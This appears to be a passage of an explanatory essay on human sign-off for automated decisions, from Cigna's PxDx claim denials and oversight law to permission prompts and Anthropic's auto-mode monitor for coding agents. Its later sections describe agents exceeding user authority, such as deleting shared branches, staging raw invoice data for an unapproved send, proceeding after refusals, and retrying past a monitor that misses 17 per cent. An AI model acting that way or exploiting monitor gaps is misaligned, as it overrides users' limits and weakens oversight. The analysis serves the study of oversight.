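Cigna calls the system PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which it considered each necessary. When a doctor billed Cigna for a procedure on the list, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the claim went to a medical director (a doctor Cigna employs to review claims), who signed the denial.

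According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At two minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took ten seconds.

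Former executives said an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change made financial sense only if doctors barely looked at the claims.

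Cigna's officials deliberated more when they added the nerve test than its doctors did when they signed the denials. The officials weighed savings against unhappy customers and decided thousands of future claims at once, which is work over the loop. But a list of codes can't include every relevant fact about a patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay.

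He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently considered his records, so opening the file doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Most patients never got that far, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal.

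### Cigna's reply

In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a page responding to the reporting, the company said that the system covers about 50 tests and procedures and pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically. According to Cigna, the check takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone getting care. A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also said that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

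If the same 94 per cent applied in the two months that ProPublica examined, software paid about 4.7 million claims without involving a doctor. This supports Cigna's point about speed, though a former executive objected that the company already paid such claims before PxDx. Fast payment of matching claims is also irrelevant to how doctors handled the rest.

The two sides disagree on that question. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for Cigna and for patients suing it, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without giving another. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. The review Cigna described involves more than clicking, but less than reading the patient's file.

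Cigna also insists that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna may well be right that PxDx involves no AI or machine learning, which matters because several new laws restrict only AI.

### A director who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), saying that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain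 language.

California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care on medical grounds. The court found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of this law, because doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The ruling was also partly in Cigna's favour. Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that their claims had never gone through it. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, so a patient may be entitled to a doctor's decision without being entitled to payment.

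According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, apparently in the same case. Another group of patients is pursuing a similar case in Connecticut.

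### What US states require

State legislatures have acted faster than the courts. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* counted at least four states that restricted the use of AI in health insurance in 2025. Illinois and California had done so in 2024, and more states followed in 2026. The laws look similar, but most would do little about PxDx.

| Law | Main requirement | Would it cover PxDx? |
|---|---|---|
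| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement | Probably |
| Nebraska LB 77 | An AI algorithm is never the sole basis for a denial | Doubtful, if PxDx is not AI |
| Washington SB 5395, in force since June 2026 | Only health professionals deny requests on medical grounds, and AI is never the sole means | Doubtful, if it covers only requests made before treatment |
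| Utah SB 319, in force from January 2027 | Reviewers use independent medical judgement, and insurers disclose their use of AI | Probably not, because it concerns approval before treatment |

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* distinguishes review before treatment from review afterwards, the kind PxDx does. According to the National Law Review, Utah's law amends the state's rules on preauthorization, so it does not cover later decisions about bills. Arizona's law covers both kinds of review, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

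"Not the sole basis" is also a weak standard, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis, however little thought went into it. Washington's law also requires systems to consider individual patient data and insurers to report each year on AI-assisted denials, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

According to the American Medical Association, Arizona's bill began as a restriction on AI, but the final version barred medical directors from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source". This wording covers a simple table of codes as well as a neural network. Because the law doesn't single out AI, it may also be less vulnerable to a federal executive order that seeks to override state AI rules.

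### What makes a signature a decision

A doctor who signs a denial has made a decision only if they could realistically have reached a different one. They need time to consider the claim, information beyond the software's result, the competence to judge the claim, and the authority to disagree without it counting against them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer understands the system, can intervene, has the self-control to act on their own judgement and shares the aims of the oversight.

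| Condition | What is known about PxDx | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.2 seconds per denial on average, which Cigna disputes | Logs of the time spent on each claim |
| Information | Codes and coverage policy, but no patient file | A record of what the doctor opened |
| Competence | The medical directors are doctors | Whether their expertise suits the claim |
| Authority to disagree | Cigna says they approved denials if they agreed | How often they refused |
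| No penalty | Monthly scorecards count the claims each doctor handled; Cigna says there is no incentive to deny | Whether the scorecards affect pay or promotion |

A review can be worthless if it fails even one condition. A doctor who had an hour for each claim but saw only the two codes could only repeat the software's comparison. Even if the doctor had the whole file and an hour to read it, a manager who expected 3,000 denials a day could still make the review impossible.

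A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, shows how a target can discourage staff from disagreeing with software. UnitedHealth's nH Predict software forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that, according to internal documents, the subsidiary behind it aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Even if the target applied only to an average, an employee who let one patient stay longer would have had to send another home sooner to meet it.

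Appeals are a poor substitute for a proper first decision. The same lawsuit alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals, but that only 0.2 per cent of patients who were denied coverage appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nobody reviewing the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent can't be applied to all denials, and the error rate among those not appealed is unknown.

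An insurer could test its reviewers directly by adding some denials that it knows to be wrong. If a reviewer catches each one with probability c, the chance of missing all n of them is

(1 − c)ⁿ

A reviewer who catches one wrong denial in seven would miss 20 in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who misses all 20 is therefore probably catching fewer than one in seven, and may not be reading the claims at all. A reviewer would hardly notice 20 extra cases among 121,000.

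Formal definitions of human involvement don't settle whether a signature is a decision. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a doctor is in the loop if the process requires their signature. Chiodo and colleagues borrow from the theory of computation and treat the person as a source that a program can consult. They count a question to the person as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and they don't count halting the process as a result. Under this definition, a doctor who can only sign a batch or hold it back is doing what they call trivial monitoring. If the doctor can also order Cigna to pay, the process ends with one real question to the doctor.

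The same signature can therefore be both necessary and trivial, whether or not the doctor reads the claim. Chiodo and colleagues also note that deeper human involvement, in which a doctor and a program answer each other's questions several times, makes it easier to follow how they reached a result but harder to determine who was responsible for a mistake.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

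European data protection law applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

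The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a perverse incentive, because an organisation can escape the rule by adding a person to the process. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the article, so the people affected lack its protection and often know little about what the human did. They call it humanwashing when companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is.

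In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines meant to close this gap. Under them, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. By this standard, PxDx as ProPublica described it would probably count as solely automated, even though a doctor had to sign each denial.

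The EU Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay, and a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a negative assessment. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would not be required to.

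This prevents companies from avoiding the rule by splitting a decision between two organisations, but the court set no figure for "strongly". A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score would clearly meet the test. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment would not, because they largely ignored the AI's advice, and many real lenders fall somewhere between these two cases.

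In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court considered the employees' role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. Companies therefore need evidence of what a reviewer did. In another ruling that day, the court gave drivers greater access to information about Uber's automated decisions.

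The United Kingdom adopted a similar standard in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result. The Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but keeps stricter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about significant automated decisions, comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest them. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

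The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers more practical guidance. It expects reviewers to take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available information and have the authority and competence to go against it. Wilson and colleagues object that academic papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this. Their objection is fair, but the guidance at least rules out a reviewer who routinely accepts the software's recommendations.

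### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively during use. Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. Baum and Laux therefore see different requirements in the two articles. Many readers take Article 22 to require a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system from outside.

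Under the first three paragraphs of Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, and the fifth adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

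| Clause | What it requires | A difficulty from an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | The overseer can understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals |
| 14(4)(b) | The overseer can remain aware of automation bias | The US Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software |
| 14(4)(c) | The overseer can interpret the output correctly | The Patriot's screen showed an aircraft as a missile |
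| 14(4)(d) | The overseer can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The school-bus agent could answer the car's question but did not control what followed |
| 14(4)(e) | The overseer can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The 737 MAX's cut-out switches also disconnected the electric trim |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it | A second check may rely on the same faulty data as the first |

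Clause (b) is the weakest. A provider can make people aware of automation bias with a warning on the screen, but in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Clause (e) is better than its popular name, the "stop button", suggests. It requires a safe state, which matters because stopping can itself cause harm, and the word "intervene" allows controls short of stopping.

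The two-person rule works best if the checkers make different mistakes. If each misses one false match in ten, independently of the other, both miss only one in a hundred. But if one false match in twenty looks too much like the right person for anyone to tell them apart, both checkers will miss at least 5 per cent. The Act requires the two people to check separately, which helps only with mistakes the checkers make independently. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

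Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the five conditions for a real decision, the two articles together cover information, competence and authority fairly well. They cover time and freedom from penalties only indirectly, through words such as "effectively" and "support". Neither article limits how many decisions one overseer handles, so a deployer could satisfy most of the clauses and still fail the load condition. Chiodo and colleagues argue that both Article 14 and Article 22 oversimplify human involvement.

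A system like PxDx might not be covered by Article 14. The AI Act generally does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people have written. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, but not denying claims. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful to a European patient in van Terheyden's position.

Nobody has yet tested Article 14 in practice. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed this, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in listed areas such as hiring and lending now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. European standards bodies have been drafting a technical standard that covers human oversight. Once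 the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. Until then, companies must decide for themselves what "effectively" means.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people could not. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he warns that these policies let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Officials who would hesitate to let software decide alone may accept it if a person signs off on its decisions.

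PxDx seems to support his argument. Without a rule requiring a doctor, Cigna would have had to defend automatic denials openly. Instead it added a doctor's signature, and the arrangement lasted more than a decade before the patients sued. Wilson and colleagues give another example from a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim a human was in the loop without explaining what that person did.

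The same case also supports a reply to Green. The patients in California could challenge PxDx only because their plans and state law required a doctor to decide. Without that requirement, Cigna could have denied the claims by software alone. The requirement did not ensure a proper review, but the patients could enforce it once they learned that the review was missing. They learned this from journalists, though, so enforcement depended on a leak of internal records.

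Article 14 also improves on a rule that only requires a person to approve each decision, because it puts a duty on the provider, the company best able to change the system's design. A provider that sells a system overseers can't understand or override has broken the law, which makes it harder to blame the overseers for a design nobody could have supervised. But Article 14 won't prevent token review if regulators accept a manual, a warning and an override button as sufficient.

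Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and approve the plan. This would be slow, and private insurers don't usually seek public approval for their claims software. But an insurance regulator could still demand part of it, such as the results of a test of whether doctors catch denials known to be wrong, before allowing them to sign in batches. If the doctors failed, the insurer would have to give them more time and information, deny fewer claims, or acknowledge that the denials are automatic and defend them on that basis.

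## Coding agents: approving commands and approving plans

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests software by editing files and running commands, usually on the user's own computer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Cigna's doctors signed denials for patients they would never meet. Programmers who use coding agents have a stronger reason to read what they approve, because their own files are at risk, but they also approve nearly everything. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it changed a file or ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many users so that software approves these actions instead, and published an experiment to support the change.

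### How an agent asks permission

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the harness. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these steps. Before a step that could do harm, the harness pauses and shows the user the command. The user can approve it once, approve all commands of that kind, or refuse.

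The prompts add up because the agent asks for approval at each step of what the user thinks of as a single task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a programmer who asks Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code. That request can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent writes, each command it runs and each call it makes to another service. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users who turned the prompts off would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Answering 200 prompts at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, during which the agent would have to wait.

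Reading the prompt may not help much either. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the file setup.py contains, so the user would have to open the file to know what they are approving. The command "cargo build" compiles the program, but it also runs scripts that came with other people's code. One of those scripts could copy the user's private login key, and the prompt would still show only "cargo build".

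Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do. More careful reading would not help with either kind of failure. People report disasters more often than uneventful sessions, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often approval fails.

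### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

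The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
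| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 5 per cent of those. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline like the one in Mackworth's vigilance experiments. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the swap, so the testers who had reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Either way, fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

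The setting probably made the testers less careful than developers at work. A tester has no stake in the code and may reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment can do real damage. Anthropic was also justifying its own product. It chose the commands and does not list them in the article. Nor does it report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, although a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave with their own projects, but only a very large correction would bring the testers level with auto mode.

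Two independent experiments also measured how often people refuse harmful requests, though neither repeats Anthropic's. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task.

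| Experiment | People | Requests per person | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Varied, more than 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |

People in the two smaller experiments did much better, while still approving more than 90 per cent of the legitimate requests. But they had few requests to judge, and a large share of those were harmful. Yan also described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous request, in some cases after dozens of routine ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most, but together they suggest that the 13.6 per cent figure is due as much to the conditions as to the people.

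### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic found that in everyday use, the same users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

The difference suggests that people engage with plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the work begins, when it is still easy to change. It also covers choices the user has opinions about, such as which part of a program to change and in what order. A request to approve a command interrupts work already under way and concerns a technical detail that the user had delegated to the agent.

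It doesn't follow that people are better at detecting danger in plans. The share of requests that people reject depends on three things:

rejection rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of requests that deserve rejection, h is the share of those that the user rejects, and f is the share of acceptable requests that the user rejects anyway. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | p | h | f | Rejection rate |
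|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer of commands | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Inattentive reviewer of commands | 1% | 14% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Careful reviewer of plans | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |
| Reviewer who rejects plans as a matter of taste | 5% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

If one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A 39 per cent rejection rate for plans could come from people who spot serious mistakes or from people who prefer a different design. To test whether reviewers spot serious mistakes, someone would have to insert dangerous plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

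A harmless plan can also be carried out with a harmful command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user would have had no reason to object to a plan that read "remove old branches".

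Refusing a command has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the plan intact. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several of Codex's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. The paper recommends letting users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

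Some dangers are visible only across a series of commands, not in the plan or in any single command. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

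Their experiment tested four ways of showing such requests. Each group had 20 people, who judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests between them.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
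| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. A hundred decisions would also take 55 minutes with the stated consequence, compared with 27 minutes with the short description, so better prompts work only if the agent asks far less often.

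### Watching instead of approving

Many experienced users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used Claude Code up to early 2026, found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among new users.

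Anthropic interprets this as these users moving from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). This could be better supervision, because someone who follows the work as a whole can notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which no single command would reveal. In the independent survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent of developers said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

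But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. A user who approves every step can correct the agent at the next prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. Some of the increase may therefore be corrections that users would previously have made at a prompt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approval. The most experienced group is also unusual. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it was published in February had averaged about five a day.

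Users' reasons for interrupting aren't clearly about safety either. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the study did not measure harm, and it relied on Claude to classify the reasons.

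Watching an agent helps only if the user has time to intervene, so it suits mistakes that build up gradually, while a single irreversible step needs a check beforehand. If the agent starts on a wrong approach that would take 20 minutes, a user who notices after three can save most of the effort. If it deletes a folder, the command may finish before the user has read it. Programming suits watching because developers can test code before releasing it and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that the same habits may not carry over to work that is harder to verify.

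Some people who stop approving an agent's actions don't start monitoring it instead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2 per cent of respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of this group probably monitor closely at other times. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a deadline three hours away.

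The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. As with Waymo's cars, this brings in a person only when the software registers uncertainty.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiments on approval support that conclusion, although Anthropic sells autonomous agents and so has a commercial interest in it. The usage study shows how supervision changes with experience, but it can't show that the new form of supervision prevents more harm than the old one.

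### Rules that users write themselves

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Working over the loop in this way ought to produce better decisions. Yan's experiment tested this idea with 35 people, who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

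They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked.

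It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk and treated the prompts as a formality. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without needing anyone's attention. They held even when users clicked through prompts out of habit, as the hard blocks on Citigroup's trading system did when the soft blocks failed.

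Programmers often write rules for the opposite purpose, to stop the prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. An interpreter rule may save the user one click on a harmless script, but it also approves every script the agent writes afterwards.

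Software could instead learn the rules from a user's past clicks, but those clicks are poor evidence of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues asked developers about permissions, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees described approving familiar prompts because they were in a hurry. A system that treated such approvals as preferences would permanently allow actions that the user had approved out of habit.

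### Letting software approve the routine

Few actions need a person's judgement. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is few enough for a person to consider properly, if something else picks them out.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why asking a reviewer about only some actions could be safer than asking about all of them. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 deliberately difficult actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when 64 per cent of all actions were sent to the reviewer, compared with 57 per cent when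 every action was sent.

Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The benefit also depends on how well the software chooses. Given 100 actions, the same reviewer catches about 56 per cent of the dangerous ones on average. If software passes on only 25 actions, including 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches that 90 per cent. If the 25 include only half of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 50 per cent, which is worse than reviewing all 100. A real reviewer would catch fewer in all three cases, since even Anthropic's fresh testers blocked only 17 per cent.

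Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because the user can review and reverse such edits later. A second AI model checks most other actions, based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the second model toward approval. In this check, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions.

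In March 2026, Anthropic published results for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduced the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it also let more dangerous ones through. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed.

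In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed change tidied up, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows what they meant, so a short question to them would be most valuable in these cases.

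When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. This keeps false alarms cheap, but it gives a persistent agent more than one attempt. If the check misses each dangerous action with probability 17 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

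1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

In practice, the second attempt is often harmless, which is the purpose of letting the agent continue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode will look safer than it is if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode.

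In March, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, but still advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. Both positions are defensible if few people review actions carefully, as Anthropic's data on approvals suggest.

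### Who checks the checker

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because whatever misleads the first may mislead the second. They also argue that instructions leave out some of what a user wants, and that no model, however capable, could infer the missing part. In April 2026, they reported that none of the 21 deployed agent systems they studied relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Auto mode has since moved closer to doing so, with a person as the fallback.

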